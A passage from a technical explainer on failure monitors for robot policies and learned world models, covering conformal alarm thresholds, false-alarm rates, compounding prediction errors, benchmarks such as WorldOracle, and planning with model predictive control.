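In this first stage, the network learns to predict features of a later image from the current view and the robot's commands, infer the commands from views before and after a movement, and fill in hidden parts of an image. The developers then keep the parts that interpret images and discard the parts that make these predictions. In the second stage, they train the monitor on a small set of labelled runs to recognize the current phase of the task, its completion and any failure. The monitor needs only the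 instruction and the camera images, so it also works with robots that run on conventional code.

With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time, more often than a version of Robometer trained on the same labels. It was worse at detecting failures, with an average precision of 46% against Robometer's 59%. Average precision summarizes what share of alarms are correct across different thresholds. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor scored higher, at 72% against 68%. One likely reason for its weaker failure detection with 52 runs is that the unlabelled recordings show mostly normal work, so the network learns from them what each phase looks like but little about how it can go wrong.

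Ajith and colleagues then ran 40 trials in which a real two-armed robot packed reels into a tote. RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. No false alarm triggered a recovery, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. Each check takes up to 200 milliseconds, long enough for the warehouse robot to travel 40 centimetres at 2 m/s.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

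Several of these monitors use conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from held-out examples so that a chosen error rate holds on average. Suppose a developer has 50 successful runs of the arm and wants at most 5% false alarms. The alarm goes off if the score exceeds the threshold at any step, so the developer takes the highest score from each run and sorts the 50 scores. The threshold is the 49th smallest, because 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49.

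The calculation uses 51 because it counts the new successful run along with the 50 calibration runs. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it is one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th smallest calibration score, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

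Agia and colleagues set a 5% false-alarm target for their chair-pushing robot but calibrated the threshold on only ten runs, which is too few to guarantee that rate. Even if the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, a new successful run has a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding it. A 5% target requires at least 19 runs.

The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs the developer might have collected. Some sets contain unusually low scores and produce a threshold that is too low. For any one set of 50, there is a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. Podolinsky and colleagues compared calibration methods in 14 experiments with simulated tasks. Even on tasks that the calibration data covered, a standard conformal threshold met its target in only 57% to 71% of the experiments. Small test sets may account for some of the misses.

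If two monitors each have a false-alarm limit of 5% and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate can reach 10%. Requiring both to agree, as FIPER does, keeps the combined rate within 5%.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If a developer calibrates the arm with opaque vases, the guarantee does not cover runs with glass ones. In FIPER's tests, the stricter threshold had an average target of 5.5% false alarms but flagged 16% of successful runs, many of them under conditions that the calibration runs did not include. One response is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold during operation.

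Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require data from failed runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a robot rarely fails, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 runs and 20 of them fail. A monitor that detects 90% of failures catches 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 successful runs, which makes 49 false alarms. An operator who responds to all 67 alarms will find nothing wrong in nearly three out of four cases.

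Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an alarm is real. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, this probability is *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*). In the example, it is 27%. Catching every failure would add only two real alarms and leave the 49 false ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false alarms and the 18 real ones.

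A monitor can look better than this in research tests because they contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. If half the runs failed, as in the tests of Progress Probes, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Operators may turn the system off if it gives frequent false alarms, as the F-16 pilots were expected to do in response to needless pull-ups.

### Good separation in hindsight, noisy warnings in use

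A score can separate failures from normal operation very well in recorded data and still produce poor warnings. Mahato and Ren showed this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), using OpenVLA, a publicly downloadable VLA. They covered part of its camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a probe on its activations to recognize the last steps before a failure.

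In the recorded failures, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that about 97% of the time it scored a step from shortly before the failure higher than another step from a failed run. But steps just before a failure are rare, and the probe's precision, averaged across thresholds, was only 0.35.

Mahato and Ren set the probe's alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images. On those same runs, the probe produced an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images, but that is too few failures to account for all the warnings.

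One reason for the noise is that the threshold limits the share of steps above it, not the share of runs with an alarm. If 5% of steps exceed the threshold, a run of 300 steps has 15 such steps, which can form several separate warnings. Conformal calibration avoids this by setting the threshold from each run's highest score. But that would raise the threshold, making the detector miss some failures and catch others later.

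Performance on new runs could well be worse. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have learned features of those particular runs. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

### What failure data add

Failed runs are hard to collect. Causing them on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings, and a good policy rarely fails on its own. In one training set in *SAFECAST* (2026), ordinary runs supplied 436 successes and only 16 failures. *SAFECAST* collected more failures by altering the images or instructions and running the policy again. For one calibration set, this produced 37 failures in 90 runs, compared with 5 in 50 ordinary runs. A monitor trained on such data may learn to recognize the alteration instead of the approaching failure.

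| Monitor | What it uses during operation | Failed runs needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, Agia and colleagues | Sampled plans and video | None |
| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Encoded images and sampled plans | None |
| Progress Probes, Bhardwaj and colleagues | Activations | None |
| RoboMonitor, Ajith and colleagues | Instruction and camera images | Some, with each moment labelled |
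| Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues | Activations | Many, each labelled only as a failure |
| VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues | Activations | Many, with the time and type of failure |

Hide-and-Seek needs the simplest failure labels, which record only whether each run failed. Training pushes the monitor's highest score in each failed run above its highest score in each successful one. This avoids labeling every step of a failed run as a failure, which would mislabel the normal steps before the mistake. Training also finds the sharpest jump in a failed run's scores and pushes the average after the jump above the average before it. The monitor can then learn roughly when failures begin without labels for individual steps.

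Park and colleagues compared monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. With OpenVLA on tasks absent from the monitor's training data, Hide-and-Seek scored 83%. Sentinel's consistency score reached 62% and FIPER's uncertainty score 60%, and neither used failure data. The comparisons included only half of Sentinel and half of FIPER, so the complete systems might have done better.

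Bhardwaj and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared their probe with SAFE, an earlier classifier, which they trained on the same 300 successful runs plus 300 failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one version of SAFE caught 77% of failures and the probe caught 64%, but SAFE's average alarm came 75% of the way through the episode, compared with 60% for the probe. On tasks absent from the training data, both separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Sentinel's consistency score, which like the probe needs no failure data, did no better than guessing in that test. The choice of signal therefore seems to matter at least as much as access to failure data.

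Timely warnings are harder to achieve. VLA-TuG, a monitor reported by Podolinsky and colleagues in November 2026, learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it detects early signs of failure rather than the aftermath. They averaged the share of failures it caught in time over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. On a real robot, the average was 48% for familiar tasks and 26% for tasks absent from the training data. SAFE scored 45% and 25%. On average, then, most failures on unfamiliar tasks came without a timely warning, even though the range included false-alarm rates that few operators would accept.

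With failure data, a developer can set limits on both kinds of error. Podolinsky and colleagues test a range of thresholds on labelled successes and failures, and keep only those that, with 90% confidence, meet their targets for both the false-alarm rate and the rate of timely detection. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the monitor cannot meet the targets. This happened in four to seven of the 14 experiments, depending on the target, and gave the developers a reason not to deploy the monitor.

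On familiar tasks, both limits held in every experiment where a threshold passed. On unfamiliar tasks, the guarantee does not apply because the new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The false-alarm limit still held in 40% to 86% of those experiments, compared with at most 21% for standard conformal thresholds.

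## How a learned world model predicts, and where its predictions go wrong

Monitors that rely on past observations and actions often warn too late, especially on unfamiliar tasks. With a world model, a monitor could warn before the action begins, but only if the model predicts correctly. Some common prediction errors result directly from how developers build and train these models.

### Encoder, dynamics model and decoder

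A typical world model has three parts. The encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the decoder, which some models lack, turns a latent state back into an image. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces the basic design to a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a small controller learned to act inside the compressed predictions.

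A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. One of the models that Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested in *Biased Dreams* compresses it into a latent state of 230 numbers.

That model is a recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer line of learning systems up to DreamerV3. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give its equations. At step *t*, *x*(*t*) is the observation and *a*(*t*) the action, and the latent state has two parts, *h*(*t*) and *z*(*t*):

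- Sequence model: *h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *z*(*t* − 1), *a*(*t* − 1))
- Encoder: *z*(*t*) ~ *q*(*z*(*t*) | *h*(*t*), *x*(*t*))
- Dynamics predictor: *ẑ*(*t*) ~ *p*(*ẑ*(*t*) | *h*(*t*))
- Decoder: *x̂*(*t*) ~ *p*(*x̂*(*t*) | *h*(*t*), *z*(*t*))

Two more networks take *h*(*t*) and *z*(*t*) as input. One predicts the reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and the other predicts whether the run continues.

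The first part of the latent state, *h*(*t*), works as a memory and can retain where the vase stood before the arm blocked the camera's view. The second part, *z*(*t*), holds what the newest observation adds. The model draws it from a probability distribution, which allows for several possible outcomes. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together serve as the dynamics model. They estimate *z*(*t*) without the new observation, and this estimate is written *ẑ*(*t*).

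While the robot works, the encoder computes *z*(*t*) from each new image to correct the latent state. A rollout has no new images, so the model uses *ẑ*(*t*) instead, combines it with the next proposed action to compute *h*(*t* + 1), and repeats. If the policy proposes ten actions for moving a mug past the vase, the model runs this loop ten times. A second rollout of the same actions may end differently, with the mug hitting the vase instead of clearing it, because each *ẑ*(*t*) is a random draw. The decoder only needs to run if somebody wants to look at the result. In one demonstration by Hafner and colleagues, the model started from five real images of a four-legged robot and predicted the next 45 from the actions alone.

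### What training rewards

Training adjusts all these networks together to reduce a loss with three terms. The prediction loss is high when the decoded image, the predicted reward or the predicted end of the run differs from the recording. The dynamics loss measures the gap between the predictor's distribution, made without the current image, and the encoder's, made with it. Training reduces this loss by moving the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's. The representation loss measures the same gap, but training reduces it by moving the encoder's distribution towards the predictor's, which makes the latent states easier to predict. This term has a tenth of the weight of each of the other two.

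If the model were trained only to make its latent states predictable, the encoder could turn every image into the same latent state, which would make prediction trivial and useless. The prediction loss discourages this because no decoder can reconstruct different images from identical latent states. Hafner and colleagues also switch off the dynamics and representation losses whenever they fall below a small fixed value, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss.

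Training this way has two weaknesses. The image error is a sum over all pixels, so the rim of a glass vase contributes far less to it than the shelf behind the vase, and the latent state may omit the rim. The dynamics loss measures only one-step predictions, each starting from a latent state that a real image has just corrected. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a 20-step rollout, which gets no such corrections, will be accurate.

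### Three families of world model

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that NVIDIA's definition centres on generating video, while the developers of Dreamer stress predicting latent states from actions. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by function. The system must predict how the outside world changes and what would happen if the robot pushed, grasped or placed something. This definition covers at least three families of model, which differ in what they predict.

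Recurrent latent models such as DreamerV3 are the smallest type of learned world model. DreamerV3 dates from 2023, but researchers still build on it, as in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026). Because the latent states are compact, long rollouts take little compute, but people cannot read these states directly. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model can hide the structure that determines whether a prediction is physically plausible.

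The second family predicts features, the lists of numbers that an encoder computes from an image, rather than the image itself. Its best-known members are Meta's V-JEPA models, including V-JEPA 2 (2025). During training, a predictor estimates the features of a missing or later part of a video, and the loss compares them with the features that an encoder computes from the real footage. The model therefore doesn't have to reproduce details such as wood grain or flickering shadows. But the loss also doesn't require the features to preserve a clear glass vase, and people can't check visually whether they do without a separately trained decoder. The boundary with the first family is becoming less clear, since several recent Dreamer variants, including *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), also train without reconstructing images.

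The third family is video generators conditioned on actions. They start from random noise and remove it in several passes, leaving a video that fits the earlier images and the robot's actions. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a system of this kind that can also answer questions about images and control a robot. It comes in three sizes, from 4 billion parameters for onboard computers to 64 billion for data centres. Cosmos 3 appeared in June, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a product page updated in August, still lists it as the current version.

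*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent design of earlier Dreamer models with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It predicts by removing noise from compressed images. The main test was in the video game Minecraft, where a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model's predictions and succeeded at 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had never built.

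| Family | What it predicts | Cost | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent models (DreamerV3) | A compact latent state, with an optional image | Low, since a rollout needs no images | Small objects and anything hard to predict |
| Feature predictors (V-JEPA 2) | Features of the coming images | Medium, with a large encoder but no image to draw | Fine visual detail and a picture that people can inspect |
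| Video generators (Cosmos 3, Dreamer 4) | Full images | High, with 4 to 50 passes through a network of billions of parameters | Weight, friction and force, which no image shows directly |

A supervisor can use a world model only if the model predicts quickly enough. Hafner and colleagues started with a conventional video generator that needed 64 passes per image and produced 0.8 images a second. Cutting the passes to four made it eleven times faster but far less realistic. Their final model, Dreamer 4, reached both good quality and 21 images a second on one H100, a data-centre chip, only after they changed the training method and the network. At that speed, predicting one second of video at 20 images a second takes about one second. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second cannot wait that long, let alone compare several possible actions one after another. Cosmos 3 uses 50 passes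 by default when it predicts the results of actions.

A world model's memory is also limited. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 bases each prediction on the last 9.6 seconds, so it can lose track of an object that has been out of view for longer.

### How small errors grow

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one and inherits its error. A simple formula for this error is *e*(*t* + 1) = *L* · *e*(*t*) + ε, where *e*(*t*) is the error after *t* steps, *L* is the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks existing error, and ε is the new error the model adds at each step. If the rollout starts without error, the total error after *n* steps is ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

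| *L*, with ε = 1 mm | Error after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 mm | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 57 mm | 443 mm |

*L* depends on the physical situation as well as the model. When a mug slides into a fitted holder, the walls push it into place, and differences in its position shrink. When an arm moves through empty space, the error in its position stays the same. A mug resting half over the edge of the shelf is more dangerous, because a small difference in position determines whether it stays or falls. If the vase stands 3 centimetres from the mug's path, an error with *L* = 1.1 exceeds that gap at the fifteenth step.

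The formula assumes that every new error pushes in the same direction, which is the worst case. Independent random errors partly cancel, and with *L* = 1 they would typically add up to about 4.5 mm after 20 steps instead of 20 mm. But the formula can also underestimate the error, because it treats *L* as constant, whereas contact can change the outcome abruptly. If the gripper closes 2 mm too far to the left, it may miss the mug's handle, so that the predicted mug rises with the arm while the real one stays on the table.

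Part of the problem is that the model is trained on real images but then runs on its own output. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues) reduces this mismatch by training under conditions closer to those of a rollout. Dreamer 4 adds slight noise to the earlier images so that small flaws in its own predictions matter less. Both methods reduce ε or *L*, but only a new observation can bring the error back to zero.

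A rollout can also appear stable while going wrong. Berger and colleagues trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and then started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. The models drifted back towards latent states that were common in training, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. Disagreement among several predictors, a common warning sign, also fell back to normal levels. In a similar test, a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became visibly unstable.

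The same models consistently predicted higher rewards than the actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states were mostly those of a figure performing well, so a rollout that drifted towards them predicted better performance. They base the drift on two-dimensional plots, which they treat as an observation and not as proof, but they measured the growing position error and the inflated rewards directly.

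### WorldOracle: predictions against real recordings

Tests on simulated runners reveal little about how well a world model predicts grasping fruit or pouring water. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compares world models with recordings of real robots and human hands. The recordings cover four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model receives the first real image and the complete sequence of recorded actions, then generates the whole video without seeing another real image.

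Most test recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row, of which roughly 40% fail. Duan and colleagues score whether each attempt ends in the right physical outcome, whether the arm and objects are in the right places, and whether those parts of the image look right. The overall score is the average of these three scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A vision-language model judges the outcomes, which could be a weak point. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single vision-language model reliably judges from a generated video whether a task is complete. Duan and colleagues make judging easier by asking the model about one visible fact at a time, such as whether the gripper holds the green cup. When people compared pairs of predictions, their choices agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the measure.

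The tests covered seven models, five of them on a two-armed robot called the AgiBot G2. The widest gap in scores was between the position of the arm and the position of the object it handled. Over the first 30 seconds, the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm but only 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models showed this gap on every type of recording. The action sequence largely determines where the arm goes, but what happens to the object depends on contact, friction and weight, which the model has to infer.

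| Model on the AgiBot G2 | Overall score, first 30 s | Overall score, full sequence | Outcome score, first 30 s | Outcome score, full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

Every model got worse over the full sequence, but at different rates. Cosmos 3 came second over the first 30 seconds and last over the whole recording, so a short test would have been misleading about its suitability for long tasks.

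A safety filter for a moving arm may need to predict only a second or two ahead, far less than 30 seconds, so errors have less time to grow. The shortest period Duan and colleagues report is the first ten seconds, over which GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1. Their results therefore don't show whether these models would work for the brief predictions that many filters need.

The ranking deserves some caution. The research team includes staff of AgiBot, which makes the G2, and of NVIDIA, which makes Cosmos 3. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its developers had first trained it on the G2's predecessor. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 20 points to 7 on another robot, the YAM. Over the full YAM recordings, Cosmos 3 had a better outcome score than GE-Sim 2.0 (62.9 versus 49.4). The gap between arm and object is a firmer result, since it appeared in every model regardless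 of earlier training.

### Missed grasps drawn as successes

A hallucination is a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what really happens. In one WorldOracle recording, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and picks up nothing. Given the same actions, a model produced a convincing video in which the gripper lifts the fruit.

How often this error occurs is unclear. O'Shei writes in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (2026) that leading models make it routinely, but Duan and colleagues do not count it separately from other wrong outcomes. Their examples also include the opposite error, in which the robot closed every drawer but the model predicted that one would be left open.

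Still, there is good reason to expect a learned world model to wrongly predict success more often than it wrongly predicts failure. O'Shei points out that in demonstrations, an object near a closing gripper nearly always moves with it. Demonstrations contain few failures because the people recording them are trying to complete the task, and developers often discard failed attempts. Ordinary runs of a competent policy also contain few failures. In the *SAFECAST* training set, 436 of 452 runs succeeded.

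A world model trained on those 452 runs would be right in 96% of them if it always predicted success. To do better, it must learn what distinguishes the 16 failures, perhaps a gap of a few millimetres between finger and fruit that covers a handful of pixels. Learning this reduces the training error only slightly, because few examples depend on it. A model that randomly samples outcomes but cannot detect the gap would do little better, since it would show a failure in about one rollout in 28, whether or not the grasp was sound.

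This bias may go unnoticed in normal operation because most grasps succeed. But a supervisor uses the world model to catch actions that will fail, and a filter that relies on a model with this bias will approve a bad grasp because the model predicts success, as it does for a good one.

The obvious remedy is to include failures in the training data. Duan and colleagues included failed or poor attempts in the dataset they recorded for the G2, about 20% of the total, so that models would learn what bad actions lead to. The models they trained on it still got many outcomes wrong. Duan and colleagues did not train a model without those attempts for comparison, so how much the attempts helped is unknown.

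Hafner and colleagues took a different precaution with Dreamer 4. In the later stages of training, half of the sequences came from stretches of play that completed a task, which helped the policy learn useful behaviour, and the other half were drawn at random from the recordings. The researchers trained the dynamics model only on the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Sequences chosen for success can therefore help a policy, which should imitate success, but harm a world model, which must also predict failure. For this precaution to work, the recordings must still include some failures.

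### Why realistic video and low average error are not enough

Developers often rate generated video by its Fréchet video distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. This distance does not measure whether each action led to the right result. A model that showed every missed grasp as a clean success could still score well, because clean grasps are common in real videos. Khose and colleagues found that this measure and a similar one for single images fail to detect the errors that matter most when policies learn from generated video.

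Measures that compare a prediction with the matching recording pixel by pixel have a different weakness, because small objects barely affect the score. In an image of 640 by 360 pixels, a vase 40 pixels wide and 80 high covers 1.4% of the area, so a model can misplace it completely and still get nearly everything else right. *WorldOlympiad 2.0* (2026) reports that one model, GR00T, scored 0.903 out of 1 for agreement with the camera's trajectory but came last for following the robot's intended path, at 0.239. Its backgrounds stayed intact even when the movement drifted off course.

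Different tests also rank the same models differently. On NVIDIA's own measure of how well a model predicts robot video from actions, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 beat Ctrl-World by 25.5 to 23.0. Over the full G2 recordings in WorldOracle, Ctrl-World had the better outcome score, 38.3 compared with 33.4 for Cosmos 3. Both results can be correct because the tests used different data, but NVIDIA's result would be a poor basis for choosing a supervisor's world model.

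A harsher test is to turn the generated video into commands and have a robot carry them out. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this. With videos from Google's Veo, the robot made contact with the object in 40% of attempts but put it on the plate in only 10%. A version of Cosmos with extra training reached 40%, and no model without such training put an object in a drawer. In a similar test in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026), most models fell to about 0% success, although one reached 41%. Some of these failures may come from the software that converts video into commands. The tests also measure whether a model can show how to do a task, which is a different skill from predicting what a given action will do.

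An average error can hide rare, large errors, even when it is measured in millimetres. Suppose one world model misplaces the mug by 4 mm in every prediction. A second is off by 1 mm in 98% of cases but by 100 mm in the other 2%, when the gripper touches something unexpectedly. The second model has the lower average error, about 3 mm. But if the vase is 30 mm from the mug's path, the first model is always accurate enough to use, while the second can predict a clear path when the mug is about to hit the vase.

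For a supervisor, the relevant measure is how often the model's errors would change the decision, for example by predicting a safe pass when the robot would collide. Developers have to measure this on the actions the policy proposes, including the bad ones. They also have to count missed dangers separately from false warnings, because an average over mostly safe actions hides the model's failure to predict a rare collision.

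## Planning and choosing actions with a world model

A world model predicts what an action will do, but other software has to choose the action. Some planners search through thousands of predicted outcomes before each movement. Other systems use predictions only to rank a few actions proposed by a policy, or only while training the policy. The method affects how quickly the robot can react and how much harm a wrong prediction can do.

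### Model predictive control

In model predictive control, the robot plans several actions ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. To find a good plan with a learned world model, developers often use the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample many action sequences at random.
2. Compute a rollout of each sequence in the world model.
3. Score each predicted end, for example by its distance from the goal.
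4. Keep the few sequences with the best scores.
5. Sample new sequences around the average of those few, with a similar spread.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then carry out the first action of the final average.
7. Observe the result and start again from step 1.

Suppose an arm must move a mug 20 centimetres in a straight line to its place on the shelf. The planner looks two moves ahead, and the world model predicts that the mug will travel exactly as far as commanded. The planner starts with six random plans.

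| Plan | First move | Second move | Predicted end | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cm | 6 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| B | 12 cm | 3 cm | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| C | 7 cm | 11 cm | 18 cm | 2 cm |
| D | 14 cm | 10 cm | 24 cm | 4 cm |
| E | 2 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 13 cm |
| F | 13 cm | 14 cm | 27 cm | 7 cm |

The planner keeps C and D. Across these two plans, the first and second moves each average 10.5 cm, with a spread of 3.5 cm for the first and 0.5 cm for the second. The planner then samples six new plans around these values. Say the best two are 9 cm followed by 10.5 cm, and 11 cm followed by 9.5 cm. Their average is two moves of 10 cm, which the model predicts will end exactly at the goal.

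The arm now makes only the first move. If the mug slips and moves 9 cm instead of 10, the next camera image shows this, and the next plan starts from 9 cm. If the arm had made both moves without a new image in between, and the mug had slipped equally each time, the mug would have stopped 2 cm short. Frequent observation keeps prediction errors from compounding, but it can't undo a collision that has already happened.

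The example also shows how the method can miss a good plan. After one round, the spread of the second move is only half a centimetre, so in later rounds the planner will rarely try moves far from 10.5 cm. If the best plan needed a second move of 3 cm, the planner would probably never find it.

### Thousands of predictions per decision

The mug example takes 24 one-step predictions because the planner tries six two-move plans in each of two rounds. Real planners need far more. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that sample 300 plans per round for 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts. In the paper's main task, each rollout has six steps, so the world model makes 54,000 one-step predictions to produce one plan.

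A graphics chip can compute a round's 300 rollouts in parallel, but each round depends on the previous round's results. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would have 3.3 milliseconds per round. The six steps within each rollout also have to run in order, which leaves about half a millisecond for each step.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC uses this kind of planning to control a real robot arm. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the developers kept the V-JEPA 2 encoder, already trained on general video, unchanged. They then trained a new network of about 300 million parameters to predict how the encoder's features change when the arm moves. The training data were less than 62 hours of robot video with the gripper's position in each frame. The video included both successful and failed attempts, but the developers did not use information about which attempts succeeded.

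A person sets the task by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner scores each plan by how far its predicted features are from the image's features. It limits each action to about 13 centimetres of movement because larger movements were rare in the training data.

The developers tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, running ten trials of each task in each one. They compared it with Octo, a VLA they had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings. In the second laboratory, they also planned with an early version of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos.

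| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not tested |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

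The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. Picking and placing a cup scored higher than grasping alone, even though it requires grasping the cup. This is possibly because the developers supplied two extra images for this task, one of the grasped object and one of the object near its destination, so the planner never had to determine the order of the steps.

On one RTX 4090 graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many samples. That is 2 milliseconds per prediction for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. A pick-and-place run has 18 planning steps, so planning takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 with Cosmos. Five minutes is tolerable if the object doesn't move, but a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 32 metres in the 16 seconds V-JEPA 2-AC needs to plan its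 first action.

The results also depend on the camera's position. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" points, and the developers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. *Library of Hands* (2026) measured the problem for three world models trained on the same robot dataset. In a simulated kitchen, the models interpreted movement commands as if the axes were rotated by 22 to 39 degrees. A 30-degree error makes a 20-centimetre movement end about 10 centimetres from its target, far enough to hit a vase beside the path.

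### Why some planners need more search

A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan, or because the world model leads it to score a bad plan above a good one. Jia and colleagues separated these causes by using the planner's own scoring to rate a known solution to each task. In a simulated task called PushT, in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, one planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of those failures, the known solution scored better than any of the 900 recorded plans the planner had tried, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had included it.

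When Jia and colleagues added movements from similar recorded demonstrations to the final candidates, success on 96 test tasks rose from 62 to 78 with one world model and from 68 to 82 with another. These are some of the better planning results of 2026, but the tasks are short and simulated, and in PushT the block moves only when the disc pushes it. *DWM* (2026) added a constant pull of gravity on the block, and a latent world model trained on this version reached only 32% success. Real objects can slide, roll and sag without being pushed, so results on the standard task probably overstate how well such planners would work on a robot.

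### Model exploitation

When the world model is wrong, more search can lead a planner to choose worse actions. Model exploitation occurs when the planner finds actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones. A high score can mean that a plan is good or that the model overestimates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

Jia and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan as *c*(*a*) = *c*_real(*a*) + ε(*a*), where *c*_real is the cost of the real outcome and ε is the prediction error. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it favours plans with a large negative ε. If *N* plans are equally good in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan's predicted cost is lower than its real cost by roughly σ√(2 ln *N*).

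Suppose every path the arm could take clears the vase by 1 centimetre, and the model's error in predicting this gap has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the planner picks the path with the widest predicted gap, that prediction averages 2 centimetres with four candidates and 4.8 centimetres with 9,000, although the real gap is still 1 centimetre. Similar plans share some of their errors, so in practice the effect of random error grows more slowly as candidates are added. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the search can reinforce them. If a model wrongly predicts success for a certain kind of missed grasp, each round of the search can move the plans closer to that grasp.

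Jia and colleagues saw this pattern in Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a door. The planner's scoring separated successes from failures very well when applied to the real final image (AUROC 0.94), but was barely better than guessing when applied to the predicted image (0.54). In one case the model predicted that the chosen plan would open the door, but the door stopped halfway. Searching four times as many plans did not improve the real outcomes. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations without the world model worked better, solving 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the researchers used the model to choose among demonstrations.

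The same planner can switch from one kind of failure to the other. On PushT, the failures became scoring failures when the researchers stored the world model's parameters at lower precision, a common way to fit a model onto a small computer. A developer who compresses a model for a robot would therefore need to retest it.

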